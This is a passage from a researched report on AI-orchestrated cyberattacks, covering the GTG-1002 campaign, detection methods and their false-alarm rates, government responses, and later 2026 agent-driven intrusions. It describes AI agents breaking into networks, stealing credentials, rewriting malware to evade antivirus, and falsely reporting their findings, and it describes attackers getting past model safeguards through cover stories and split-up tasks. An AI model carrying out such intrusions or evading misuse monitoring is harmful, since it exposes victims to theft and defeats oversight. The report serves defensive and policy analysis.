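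The program sent fixed requests to an openly available Chinese model. One asked for commands to list details of the computer, and another for commands to copy documents. The program ran whatever the model returned without checking it, then sent the results to the attackers. The model did not see those results, so it couldn't base a decision on them. The program's developers could have written the same commands into it themselves. Fixed requests are common in this kind of malware, and SentinelOne's *LABScon25 Replay* points out that they give defenders something to search for.

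The university prototype that ESET had mistaken for real malware, described in *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025), had far more autonomy. It used open models to write code for each task, check whether the code had worked and correct any errors. The model searched the computer, picked out sensitive files, and chose whether to steal, encrypt or destroy them. The researchers tested it on a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller. It almost always chose the type of attack they considered right for the machine, but on average it identified only 63 to 69 percent of the sensitive files they had planted.

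No human took part after launch, so by that measure the prototype was more autonomous than the September 2025 campaign. But its task was much easier. The researchers assumed that the program was already on the victim's computer and excluded any spread to other machines, so it did not need to perform the break-in or lateral movement, the hardest parts of the work Anthropic credits to Claude.

Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Develops Agentic AI Attack Framework* (2025) reports that the company's researchers simulated a whole ransomware attack, from first compromise to exfiltration, in 25 minutes, using AI at every stage. The company calls this a 100-fold increase in speed, apparently compared with the average of two days in 2024. But in one in five real cases attackers already took less than an hour, which is at most 2.4 times as long as the simulation. The company doesn't describe the test network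 or say how often the agents failed, so the result mainly shows that people were building such systems by May 2025. The company expected attackers to do the same, and Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* has since described a real case.

### Worms and scanning scripts

WannaCry was a ransomware worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. In May 2017 it spread to hundreds of thousands of computers without anyone having to approve the infections. It was much larger than the September 2025 campaign and involved less human direction while it ran. Attackers have also long used scripts that scan the internet for vulnerable systems and attack the ones they find.

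The main difference from earlier automated attacks may be that Claude chose its next step based on what it had found. Worms do this too in a very simple way, by checking whether a computer has a certain flaw and attacking it if it does, but their programmers have to write every such rule in advance. WannaCry relied on one flaw in Windows and couldn't use it against computers that had the update fixing it. An AI agent that finds one way in blocked can look for another that its operators never thought of.

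*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in its scale of autonomy, between systems that use tools "with preset logic" and systems that plan, act and reflect with little oversight. The September 2025 campaign had features of both, because the attack framework apparently set the order of the phases and Claude chose the steps within them.

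Older software could have done some of what Anthropic reported. A script can try stolen passwords on many machines and record which ones work. It can also match a known flaw to ready-made attack code, though Anthropic says Claude wrote its own code for the flaws it found.

Claude's sorting of stolen data, such as picking out one technology company's proprietary information, is better evidence of a difference. A script can search for the word "confidential", but its programmer can't list in advance everything a company would want to keep secret. Even Claude's mistakes support this to some extent. A scanner can raise a false alarm about a flaw, but Claude presented public information as an important discovery, a mistake software can make only if it is judging, however badly, what information is worth.

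The best evidence would be a case where Claude hit an obstacle and changed its approach. Anthropic hasn't published one for this campaign, and neither of the worked examples in its report includes a failure. In its account of GTG-2002, however, Claude came up with other methods when the first attempts to get past antivirus software failed.

Choosing each next step based on earlier findings probably distinguishes the September 2025 campaign from worms, and clearly distinguishes it from the APT28 malware. But GTG-2002 also worked this way, and the university prototype partly did, since it chose its attack based on what it found.

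### The version that stands

The title of Anthropic's report calls the operation the "first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign", which is the most defensible wording. Worms and the APT28 malware don't qualify because no AI was directing the steps, and GTG-2002 doesn't because its aim was extortion. The claim still depends on Anthropic's account of how much Claude did. The title also describes a smaller milestone than the blog post does, since an AI agent had already helped steal from organizations, including a defense contractor, for money.

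Nobody appears to have published an earlier case of this kind, but one could exist. Raz and colleagues ran their prototype on models that anyone can download, and a spy agency that did the same would leave no records with an AI company. Its victims might discover the break-in without realizing an AI had carried it out, particularly if the attackers used ordinary tools.

Any undisclosed earlier attack of this kind probably came only a few months before, because Anthropic says the abilities it would have needed were still new. When Unit 42 described its simulation in May 2025, it wrote that attackers might already be "test-driving this technology". GTG-1002 could have been one of them, since Anthropic has never said when the group started.

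## What did Anthropic, governments and defenders do about it?

Anthropic banned the operators' accounts, warned victims and partners, and improved the software that looks for misuse of Claude. Governments mostly responded with hearings, tests and guidance, until the United States restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026. Advice to ordinary organizations changed least because the attackers used ordinary tools, but organizations now have less time to follow it.

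### How Anthropic caught the operators

Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that Anthropic runs several automated systems to detect suspicious use of Claude. Some are classifiers, models trained to sort text into categories such as ordinary programming and likely hacking. Others are YARA rules, descriptions of patterns that security teams normally use to recognize malware. One of these systems raised an alert, and people began investigating immediately.

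According to Graham, this happened within two weeks of the attackers' "first confirmed offensive activity", which is the closest Anthropic has come to giving a start date. Counting back from mid-September puts the start at about the beginning of the month. The operators therefore probably hadn't been attacking since the spring, although they could have opened accounts and tested their attack framework earlier.

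Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken as long as two weeks. Graham blamed the operators' disguised traffic, their cover story and the way they had split up the work. Two weeks is quick for detecting espionage, but long when an AI agent can find and exploit a weakness in a few hours.

Anthropic shared technical indicators with partners, including other leading AI developers. Telling those developers was a sensible precaution, since a group that loses its Claude accounts can try another company's model.

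Anthropic also improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks early. It was developing new techniques for investigating large operations spread across many accounts. The November 2025 report gives no figures for how many attacks these measures would catch or how many innocent users they would flag. Anthropic's investigators used Claude to help analyze the attack.

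### When each request looks harmless

Magaziner suggested that a request for help finding vulnerabilities should raise an instant flag. But security staff routinely make such requests, so a system that flagged every one would mostly catch defenders. A company checking its own website and a spy checking somebody else's may ask for the same scan. To tell them apart, an AI company has to look at a user's requests as a whole.

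In *FragBench*, Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could do this. They reconstructed 24 reported campaigns, including GTG-1002's, as sequences of 4 to 16 small tasks. They made 100 variations of each campaign, totaling 25,400 tasks, and had AI models carry them out in an isolated environment with mock targets. For comparison, they had Claude generate records of innocent work, such as system administration and course preparation.

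A judge given one request at a time did little better than guessing, partly because the researchers had kept attack requests that such a judge would accept. They then trained seven detectors on records of the models' tool use. These records linked related actions, such as two from the same session or two involving the same file or internet address.

The seven detectors did much better. Mehta and colleagues scored them with F1, which combines the share of attack actions a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Across all the campaigns, the detectors scored between 0.88 and 0.96 out of 1.

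On the GTG-1002 reconstruction, the best detector scored 0.81 and the other six between 0.59 and 0.78. Each campaign's score counts the false alarms from all the innocent data but only that campaign's own attack actions, so these lower scores don't mean that GTG-1002 was unusually hard to spot. A detector that raises 100 false alarms scores 0.95 if it finds all 1,000 actions in a large set of attacks, but only 0.67 if it finds all 100 actions in a small one.

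False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice. In the smallest campaign, nearly all the data was innocent and the best detector misclassified about 5 percent of it, so it must have flagged roughly one innocent action in twenty. This is hard to see in the overall scores because attacks made up more than a third of the test data. At that rate, a million innocent actions on a real service, where attacks are rare, would produce about 50,000 false alarms. An AI company could use such a detector to decide which accounts to examine further, but it couldn't reasonably ban people on that evidence alone.

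The test may also have been easier than real life. In an early version, the innocent sessions were all isolated while the attack sessions formed chains, so telling them apart was almost trivial. Mehta and colleagues corrected this but acknowledge that other differences may remain. They had to write the GTG-1002 requests themselves from public information, because Anthropic has never published the real ones. Their results are good evidence for looking across sessions, but they are weak evidence of how well Anthropic's own systems work.

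### The hearing in Congress

On 26 November 2025, three Republican chairmen on the House Committee on Homeland Security asked Anthropic, Google and the encryption company Quantum XChange to testify. They wanted to hear from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025). Logan Graham appeared instead.

Two subcommittees held the hearing on 17 December. The other witnesses were Royal Hansen, who leads security engineering at Google; Eddy Zervigon, chief executive of Quantum XChange; and Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor and former security chief.

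Graham made three main requests. He wanted the government to test new models quickly for dangerous abilities, and asked Congress to give a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that already tested Claude under a voluntary agreement. He wanted AI companies and the government to have better channels for sharing information about threats. He also wanted the industry to give defenders access to capable models. Hansen agreed with the last point, comparing defenders without AI to the cobbler's children who have no shoes.

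Coates said that organizations often know about a flaw long before they fix it, a problem that better models don't automatically solve. He cited Verizon's 2025 study of data breaches, which found that organizations had fully fixed only about 54 percent of the flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, taking a median of 32 days. For flaws on the US government's list of known exploited flaws, mass exploitation could begin in a median of 5 days.

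The hearing was less informative about what the government had done. Representative Dale Strong asked how much the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency could see of such incidents, and Graham said he didn't know. Representative Josh Brecheen wanted to thank whichever part of the department had worked with Anthropic, but Graham couldn't name it. His not knowing is understandable, since he runs a testing team, but it left unclear whether the cybersecurity agency, which is responsible for protecting US civilian networks, had played any part.

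Two Democrats, Magaziner and Shri Thanedar, used much of their time to criticize President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. Graham also warned that such chips could help Chinese companies train models as good at hacking as American ones. This is a reasonable concern about future attacks, but the chips had little to do with this one, because the operators had used an American model running on American infrastructure, as Graham noted in his testimony.

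At the end of the hearing, its chair, Representative Andy Ogles, proposed an outside working group that would report to Congress. He said promises to share information were "all platitudes" without continuing conversations.

### Official responses in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, treated the campaign as evidence of what AI could already do in a real attack. The report informed governments but didn't commit them to anything.

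Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave defenders a more direct warning on 30 March. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarizes the NCSC's findings. Eighteen months earlier, the best public models had made almost no progress in a realistic simulated attack on a company. By early 2026, the best one completed more than half of the steps, for about £65 per attempt. At that price, an attacker could try thirty organizations for about £2,000. The NCSC added that the models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, and that no public model had completed the whole simulation.

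The last of these reassurances was soon out of date. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete a 32-step simulated intrusion from start to finish. It was the first model to do so, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Autonomous Cyber Operations and Europe’s Governance Gap*.

In April, the British government wrote an open letter to business leaders about AI-driven attacks. By then, AISI had found that leading models' capabilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight, according to WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*.

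The United States took the most forceful step in June, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licenses before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski write that Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. They describe concern about cyber risks as the ostensible reason for the order. The order was a response to what newer models could do, not a delayed penalty for the September 2025 campaign.

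### Which proposals did anyone adopt?

Four days after Anthropic's announcement, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo with three recommendations. IAPS called for more realistic tests of models, including tests that give them the kind of supporting software GTG-1002 had built. It wanted policymakers to protect critical infrastructure by keeping existing cybersecurity laws and grants and funding research on AI for defense. It also recommended "differential access", or giving defenders such as software developers and infrastructure operators priority in using advanced AI.

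One of the laws IAPS wanted to keep was the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some legal risks when they share information about threats. At the December hearing, about six weeks before the law was due to expire, Coates and Hansen both supported renewing it for the long term.

In January 2026, the legal and policy site Just Security published its own proposals in *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun*. It put more emphasis on organizations that can't afford good defenses, such as local hospitals and schools, and argued that they would need public money and expert help. It also called for stronger safeguards on AI models, ideally with China imposing similar requirements on its own companies.

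Governments have partly adopted realistic testing. In July 2026, the UK's AISI and the US's CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated corporate network. Anthropic practiced differential access by giving selected defenders early use of Mythos Preview. Neither example shows that the memo influenced these decisions, since both governments were already testing models and Anthropic chose its own terms of access.

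There has been less progress on funding for weaker organizations. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says a June 2026 White House executive order "begins to spell out" a federal role in coordinating defense and sharing guidelines. But CSIS was still asking Congress to fund help for small businesses, local utilities and open-source developers. Similar safeguards in China also seem some way off. In the joint tests, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

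Lawfare published a proposal for an AI Security Review Board, an independent body that would investigate AI's role in real incidents. The need for one is fairly clear, since the think tank CNAS (2026) pointed out in February that the US government had no systematic way to tell whether an attack had depended on new AI capabilities. A board with access to Anthropic's records could have checked the company's account of the September 2025 campaign without publishing anything useful to attackers.

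### Should companies release such models?

Anthropic itself asked why it should continue to develop and release models that people can misuse on this scale. It answered that the abilities the attackers had exploited also made Claude "crucial for cyber defense", and gave its own investigation as an example.

Defenders have since given better examples of how AI can help them. In June 2026, Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said that the British government was using advanced models to find vulnerabilities that would previously have taken "weeks or months" to discover (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*). Hansen argued more generally at the hearing that an attacker needs to find only one weakness while a defender has to cover all of them, and that AI could help defenders do that. He also thought that defenders far outnumber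 attackers.

The strongest reply is that the models help both sides, but giving both the same model on the same day helps attackers more, at least for a while. CNAS expected attackers to adopt AI faster because they are more willing to take risks and accept collateral damage. The delays that Coates described add to their advantage. An attacker can use a newly discovered flaw the same afternoon, while a hospital has to wait for a fix, test it, and install it without interrupting patient care.

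Anthropic's argument also has a gap. A model's usefulness to defenders is a good reason to give it to them, but releasing it to everyone needs a further argument, for example that the company can't tell who the defenders are, or that the model's other benefits outweigh the harm.

Anthropic later accepted part of this reply. It judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for public release and gave selected defenders early access so they could find and fix flaws before such capabilities spread. Anthropic still counted on the model's usefulness for defense, but no longer considered that enough to justify general release.

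Anthropic's later caution suggests that "the same abilities help defenders" was never a complete answer. When Anthropic made that argument in 2025, it didn't say at what level of ability the balance would change, and a model it considered safe enough to sell had just helped spies break into government agencies. Its later caution doesn't prove that releasing the 2025 model was a mistake, since that model was much weaker and most of GTG-1002's attempts failed.

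Restrictions can also hurt legitimate users. When Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models in June 2026, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, and some of them were presumably defenders. Restrictions also can't keep a capability from attackers for long. About three months after Mythos Preview first completed AISI's simulated intrusion, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step simulation once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten, but Moonshot was about to let anyone download Kimi K3 and run it privately.

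When attackers run a model privately, its developer can't see what they are doing or cut them off, as Anthropic could in this case. Just Security argues that GTG-1002 was discovered and stopped only because it had used a proprietary model, whose owner could do both. "Only" is probably too strong, because a victim might also have noticed the break-ins. But an AI company is much better placed than any single victim to see that one group is attacking thirty organizations.

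Early access for defenders seems the best of these options, but a head start of a few months would help little if they used it to find more flaws without fixing them. Woodward and Rogoyski worry that advanced models are finding flaws faster than organizations can fix them.

### Advice to organizations

In an open letter, the British government told businesses to take the same steps against AI-driven attacks as against traditional ones, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*. It advised company boards to take responsibility for security, and businesses to follow Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certification scheme that covers the most common attacks, and sign up for the NCSC's free Early Warning service.

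This advice fits the September 2025 campaign well. A second login check can stop an attacker from using a stolen password whether Claude or a person stole it, and a fix for a known flaw works whoever tries to exploit it. *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence*, joint guidance from New Zealand's cybersecurity center (NCSC-NZ) and its British, Canadian and Australian counterparts, also calls strong security fundamentals "most important", even though it is about using AI for defense.

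Some accounts are too specific about which basic security measures the victims had neglected. IAPS wrote that operations like this one could exploit weaknesses such as unpatched systems or default passwords. Woodward and Rogoyski cite IAPS for the stronger claim that the campaigns observed so far had exploited unpatched systems, default credentials and exposed services. Anthropic's report doesn't say that any victim of GTG-1002 had used a default password or missed an available update. These explanations are likely enough, but nobody has published evidence for them.

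The main change in the advice is about speed. Coates told Congress that automated attacks can run continuously and retry what failed, so organizations can no longer rely on periodic assessments or on having time to recover between incidents. A company that tests its defenses once a year may now need to test after every significant change. If the company takes a month to install an urgent update, shortening that delay is probably a better investment than a new product to detect AI.

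The NCSC found that AI attacks tended to be noisy, which is a good reason to improve monitoring, but an alarm only helps if someone responds. An organization without staff at night could let software disconnect a suspicious machine and have a person review the decision in the morning. This will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, so a hospital would need to exempt equipment that patients depend on.

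The newer part of the advice is to use AI for defense. Anthropic suggested using it to sort alerts, detect threats, find vulnerabilities and respond to incidents. Governments, which don't share Anthropic's commercial interest, have given similar advice. UK AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduced joint work with the NCSC on using AI for tasks such as making systems harder to attack and improving threat detection.

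By mid-2026, defenders also had to plan for previously unknown flaws. Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. GTG-1002 hadn't needed anything so advanced. Installing updates promptly can't protect against a flaw that has no fix yet, but NCSC-NZ's *Frontier AI* (2026), New Zealand's guidance of 18 June, still concluded that "the best line of defence remains effective security controls". Some of those controls work even after a break-in. If a company separates its networks and gives each account access only to what it needs, an intruder who gets in through an unknown flaw can't easily reach everything else.

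CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* warned that defenders risk "preparing for the wrong fight" if they concentrate on hypothetical new AI-discovered flaws and neglect faster, cheaper versions of existing attacks. That warning still applies to small organizations with limited budgets. They should require a second login check and install updates quickly before paying for their own AI agent, which would also need access to their systems and someone to supervise it.

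## Have later attacks followed the same pattern?

The attacks that investigators reported in 2026 mostly follow the pattern Anthropic described, in which a person chooses the target and the goal and AI agents do most of the hands-on work. Anthropic was right that the method would spread. It was probably also right that less skilled people would use it, although the evidence that attacks need fewer people is stronger than the evidence that they need less skill. Its view that AI errors were an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks has held up less well, because models can now take over a hardened test network without help.

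The evidence for some newer cases is also better. Nearly everything known about the September 2025 campaign comes from Anthropic, but in 2026 Unit 42 and Amazon read AI agents' records on servers that attackers had left exposed, and Unit 42 investigated another attack from the victim's side.

### An agent that failed and exposed its owner

In a report that IT Brew dates to 30 July 2026, Unit 42 described a Chinese-speaking hacker in Zhuhai. The hacker ran a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek through an open-source agent framework and sent it instructions from a messaging app. In one session in May, the hacker gave the model a task, and Unit 42 recovered no human instructions after that. The model picked flaws to exploit, downloaded attack code others had published, looked for vulnerable systems and tried to break in.

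All of DeepSeek's attempts failed. A search engine for internet-connected systems listed 25,209 installations of one product in China. DeepSeek sampled about 100 of them, checked roughly 40 and found three running a vulnerable version. None of the three had the configuration the attack required, which DeepSeek identified only when it re-examined the attack code.

The hacker had more success in separate manual attacks, taking data from three organizations and running commands on 11 systems. Unit 42 counts over 460 targets across the manual attacks and DeepSeek's combined. Its report opens by calling the whole operation an "AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign", so readers can easily mistake that total for DeepSeek's alone. The true total may be higher, since the hacker had deleted at least one list of targets.

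Unit 42 argues that DeepSeek came close to succeeding, because targets with weaker settings would have been vulnerable. That is probably true, but a simple script running the same published code would have got into those systems too. Unit 42 also says DeepSeek did "hundreds of hours" of manual targeting analysis in minutes, which seems too high an estimate for a search and about 40 version checks. More interestingly, DeepSeek gave up on one product, compared several others and chose a new one without being told to.

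DeepSeek also exposed the operation. When the hacker asked it to start a file server, it shared the hacker's entire working folder, including target lists, access keys and its own session logs. Andy Piazza of Unit 42 told IT Brew that the researchers could read the instructions the hacker had sent to the models. Claude's false reports had slowed GTG-1002, but DeepSeek's mistake gave investigators almost all the details of the operation.

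The hacker had also tried other companies' models. The surviving Claude Code history contained little more than connection tests. OpenAI confirmed to Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked some requests and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 infers that such controls pushed the hacker toward DeepSeek. The hacker used DeepSeek through the company's own service rather than running the model privately, so the company could in principle have noticed the activity. Unit 42 doesn't mention any response from DeepSeek.

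### One company in under ten hours

On 2 September 2026, Unit 42 described an extortionist who had used AI agents to break into a company's network. The intrusion took less than ten hours and used more than 50 MITRE ATT&CK techniques, while Guru and colleagues counted 30 for GTG-1002. Unit 42 estimates that the same work would normally take human operators around two weeks.

The attacker set the objectives and made the important decisions, while specialized agents did the work, shared their results and changed their plans as they went. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* quotes Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, who called it "a human-directed intrusion in which AI orchestrated delegated tactical work". His description would also fit the September 2025 campaign.

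Unit 42 learned about the AI partly from the attacker, who mentioned it while negotiating over the ransom and might have exaggerated to frighten the victim. Unit 42 also found traces of the AI's use, such as files in which agents had passed information to one another and calls to several models at the same time. It did not name the models.

The speed is impressive but not entirely new. In Anthropic's two timed examples from the September 2025 campaign, Claude worked for a total of three to ten hours, though the examples leave out most of the lateral movement in between.

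The agents tried to plant backdoors in the code the company uses to set up its cloud systems, but ordinary restrictions on who could change that code blocked them. They succeeded elsewhere, and used stolen keys to run later steps of the attack on the company's own AI services. The attacker also had an agent leave behind an 80-page report on the company's weaknesses.

### Spies, students and a hacktivist

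Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In all the hacking cases, the attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, not the more capable Fable or Mythos models.

GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group, targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They included ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies and defense companies. The group stole mail records from at least eight organizations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority.

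Claude harvested credentials and moved through victims' networks for GTG-20006, but a human made each targeting decision. GTG-1002 had given Claude more freedom in 2025, letting it choose its next targets inside a network. Other parts of the Russian operation ran unattended, including scheduled jobs that renewed stolen access.

GTG-20006 also used custom malware, while GTG-1002 had relied mostly on free tools. GTG-20006's agents checked whether security products recognized the malware and, if so, rewrote it. *AI-Powered Espionage Campaign Targets Government Linux Infrastructure* (Porat and Fakterman, 2026), an October report for Unit 42, describes another campaign that combined AI with custom malware. If agents can easily rebuild malware that investigators have exposed, defenders gain less from publishing their findings.

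GTG-50029, the hacktivist who worked from stolen access keys, was a single French-speaking person who targeted 42 political parties, media outlets, think tanks and related organizations and got into at least 14. The hacktivist then built a dark web service where anyone could search by name for people affiliated with a political movement.

GTG-10007, the group that included two students, targeted roughly fifty organizations and took data from or gained access to at least three: an education technology company, a retailer and a Southeast Asian government agency. Anthropic says the members did hands-on work only against victims in China. If so, the group's automated workflows probably got the Southeast Asian agency's records with little human help, although Anthropic doesn't say this explicitly.

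Criminals in the ShinyHunters network worked on a larger scale. An affiliate breached one software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The theft of access tokens from more than 40 companies took about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work.

Anthropic warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm. In several of the most serious compromises it reported, a human directed every step. An agent lets one person attack more organizations at lower cost, but the harm from each breach still depends on the victim and what the attacker takes.

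### The Cairn campaigns

Cairn is an open-source framework for penetration testing, in which a company pays people to attack its systems and find weaknesses. A user describes a starting point and a goal in plain language, and Cairn coordinates several agents to reach the goal. It gives anyone much of what GTG-1002's engineers had to build themselves.

On 12 November, Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) gave the most detailed account of a Cairn case. According to EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026), the attackers ran 25 operations in August and September against at least 19 organizations, and gained access or retrieved data at 10 of them. Operations lasted from about 20 minutes to more than 50 hours. Thirteen used GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, and the other twelve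 used two versions of DeepSeek V4.

The operators chose the targets and goals, sometimes supplied their own research, and could step in while an operation was running. Unit 42 thinks one person or a small group was responsible.

Unit 42 found unauthorized administrator accounts on a semiconductor company's production system. At a US teachers' union, Cairn's logs documented access to more than a million member records, though Unit 42 could not establish that the attackers had copied them all. The attackers also overwrote a live ballot document at an organization that sets industry standards. This may have been an AI agent's mistake, since spies usually avoid damaging files because it draws attention.

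Ten of 19 is a success rate of 53 percent, about four times the rate in the September 2025 campaign if GTG-1002 breached four of 30 targets. This doesn't mean that the agents had become four times as good. Unit 42 said there were "at least" 19 targets, so the real rate could be lower, and it counted any unauthorized access or data retrieval as a success. It also blamed basic gaps such as default passwords, which suggests that many of the targets were easy.

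Unit 42 was also more careful about attribution than Anthropic had been. Zorz (2026), in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*, calls the attackers Chinese-speaking. Unit 42 judged with moderate confidence that the attack was intelligence collection connected to China, based on the language of the attackers' instructions, the models they used and the organizations they targeted. It said this evidence did not confirm that the Chinese government was involved.

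Amazon observed Cairn separately, according to *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026). On 10 September, its investigators found a publicly accessible server containing a record of an operator's instructions and the agents' actions against universities in East Asia. The operator supplied addresses and a goal but did not choose each step.

Amazon's account is unusually useful because it includes failures. In one failed attempt, the agents took 148 actions over 16 hours. In another, they spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of credentials. But the attacker did breach at least one university, and in one case the agents may have discovered a previously unknown flaw. A person would probably have given up on some of these targets much sooner, but running an agent for extra hours costs the operator very little.

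### The cases side by side

The table compares the September 2025 campaign with seven later cases. Observers counted targets and breaches in different ways, so the numbers give only a rough sense of scale and are a poor basis for comparing the agents' skill.

| Case | AI | Human role | Targets | Confirmed breaches | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 campaign | Claude | Chose targets, approved critical steps | About 30 organizations | A handful, perhaps four | Anthropic |
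| Zhuhai hacker, May 2026 session | DeepSeek | Set the agent's task and ran separate manual attacks | Over 460, by agent and by hand | None by the agent; by hand, data from 3 organizations and commands run on 11 systems | Unit 42 |
| GTG-20006, reported September 2026 | Claude | Made each targeting decision | More than 20 organizations | Mail from at least 8 | Anthropic |
| GTG-50029, spring 2026 | Claude | One person chose targets and directed agents | 42 organizations | At least 14 | Anthropic |
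| GTG-10007, reported September 2026 | Claude | Built the workflows and joined in some intrusions | About 50 organizations | At least 3 | Anthropic |
| Ten-hour breach, reported September 2026 | Unnamed frontier models | Set objectives, made important decisions | 1 company | 1 | Unit 42 |
| Cairn campaign, August–September 2026 | GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 | Chose targets and goals, could step in | At least 19 organizations | Access or data at 10 | Unit 42, via EconoTimes |
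| Cairn attacks on universities, found September 2026 | Agents run through Cairn | Supplied addresses and a goal | East Asian universities | At least one | Amazon, via Greig |

In every row of the table, a person started the agents. People also chose the targets in most cases, but DeepSeek picked its own in the Zhuhai session. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, was different because the agents were models under evaluation, not tools an attacker had chosen.

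### Common habits and the traces agents leave

*Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), which Unit 42 published on 24 November, covers more than ten campaigns from July to September 2026. The targets included governments, manufacturers, hotels and schools, according to *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026). In every campaign, the attackers first got in through a vulnerable web application and then handed the work to an agent. The human set the objective and made strategic choices, such as telling the agent to go after a payment system. The agent explored the network, collected credentials, moved to other systems and reported back.

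These agents had less to do than Claude did in the September 2025 campaign, because Claude had also found and exploited the initial weakness. But the overview includes examples of agents changing their approach after a failure, which Anthropic's 2025 report did not. One agent tried five methods of gaining more access, one after another. When another agent's first route to a company's cloud credentials was blocked, it obtained them by a different route.

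Unit 42 also measured speed from the victims' side. The median gap between commands fell about 17-fold, from 23.9 seconds when a human was working to 1.4 seconds after an agent took over. In one attack, an agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity over two days.

That measurement helps with an old argument about the request rate in the September 2025 campaign. Two or three agents working in parallel, each with a gap of 1.4 seconds between commands, would together issue about two commands per second, which fits Anthropic's corrected claim of multiple requests per second. A command on a victim's system isn't quite the same as a request to Claude, so the comparison shows that the claim is plausible but doesn't prove it.

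Agents leave other signs besides their speed. In all of the campaigns, they organized their commands under neat section headings and wrote overly descriptive comments. In more than half, notes in their scripts explained what they were doing and why, which a human intruder has little reason to tell the victim. In the ten-hour breach, Unit 42 found structured notes and paired folders.

Defenders can look for these signs now, but the signs may not last. An attacker could tell an agent to stop writing comments, and later models may have different habits. Bursts of activity will probably be harder to hide, because an agent that slows to a human pace loses much of its advantage. These signs are also of little use for attribution. Agents write fresh code for each victim, so investigators have fewer recurring clues to connect one attack to another.

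The traces attackers leave also affect which attacks become public. Unit 42 can recognize an agent only by the signs it leaves, and the Zhuhai hacker and the operator that Amazon found both left a server open to the internet. The best-documented attackers of 2026 may therefore be among the more careless ones.

### Did the methods spread?

Anthropic was most clearly right in predicting that the methods would spread. Within a year, Unit 42, Amazon, Google and Anthropic had all reported, from different evidence, that attackers were using agents in this way.

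Ready-made software explains much of the spread of these attacks. GTG-1002 had to build its own attack framework, but Anthropic says that GTG-50029 and GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, used publicly available ones. GTG-50020 attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, about as many targets as the September 2025 campaign had in total. *ARTEX and Friends* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) advises companies on responding to intrusions in which attackers use ARTEX and similar frameworks. *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026) reports that at least three groups had abused Cairn by October. *China-nexus actor uses AI tool in campaign targeting US defense, semiconductor industries* (Jones, 2026) mentions another campaign in which attackers used a penetration-testing framework to steal cloud credentials.

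The hundred organizations in Arghire's headline could include some of the ten in Unit 42's account or the universities in Amazon's, since all three accounts involve Cairn in the same few months. Adding the figures together could therefore count some organizations more than once.

Attacks of this kind would probably have spread in much the same way even if Anthropic had never caught GTG-1002. Packages that connected AI agents to security tools were already available when Anthropic published its report in November 2025, and models were improving quickly. The spread therefore does not show that other attackers copied the group. Anthropic says that the operating model has "now proliferated across every class of actors we investigated", but it based this on cases that it picked for being notable.

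The method has spread to other companies' models, so any one AI company can achieve less by banning accounts. Anthropic could cut GTG-1002 off from Claude, but it had no control over the models used in the Cairn campaign, which all came from Chinese companies.

The number of attacks is a rough measure of how much AI helps attackers. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their number of attacks since they began delegating mundane tasks to AI. If human labor were the only limit, having AI do 80 to 90 percent of the work, the share Anthropic reported, would allow five to ten times as many attacks. The groups may have used the time they saved to attack harder targets, or something other than labor may limit them. The smaller increase suggests that Anthropic's percentage can't be converted directly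 into a forecast of the number of attacks.

### Did less skilled attackers use them?

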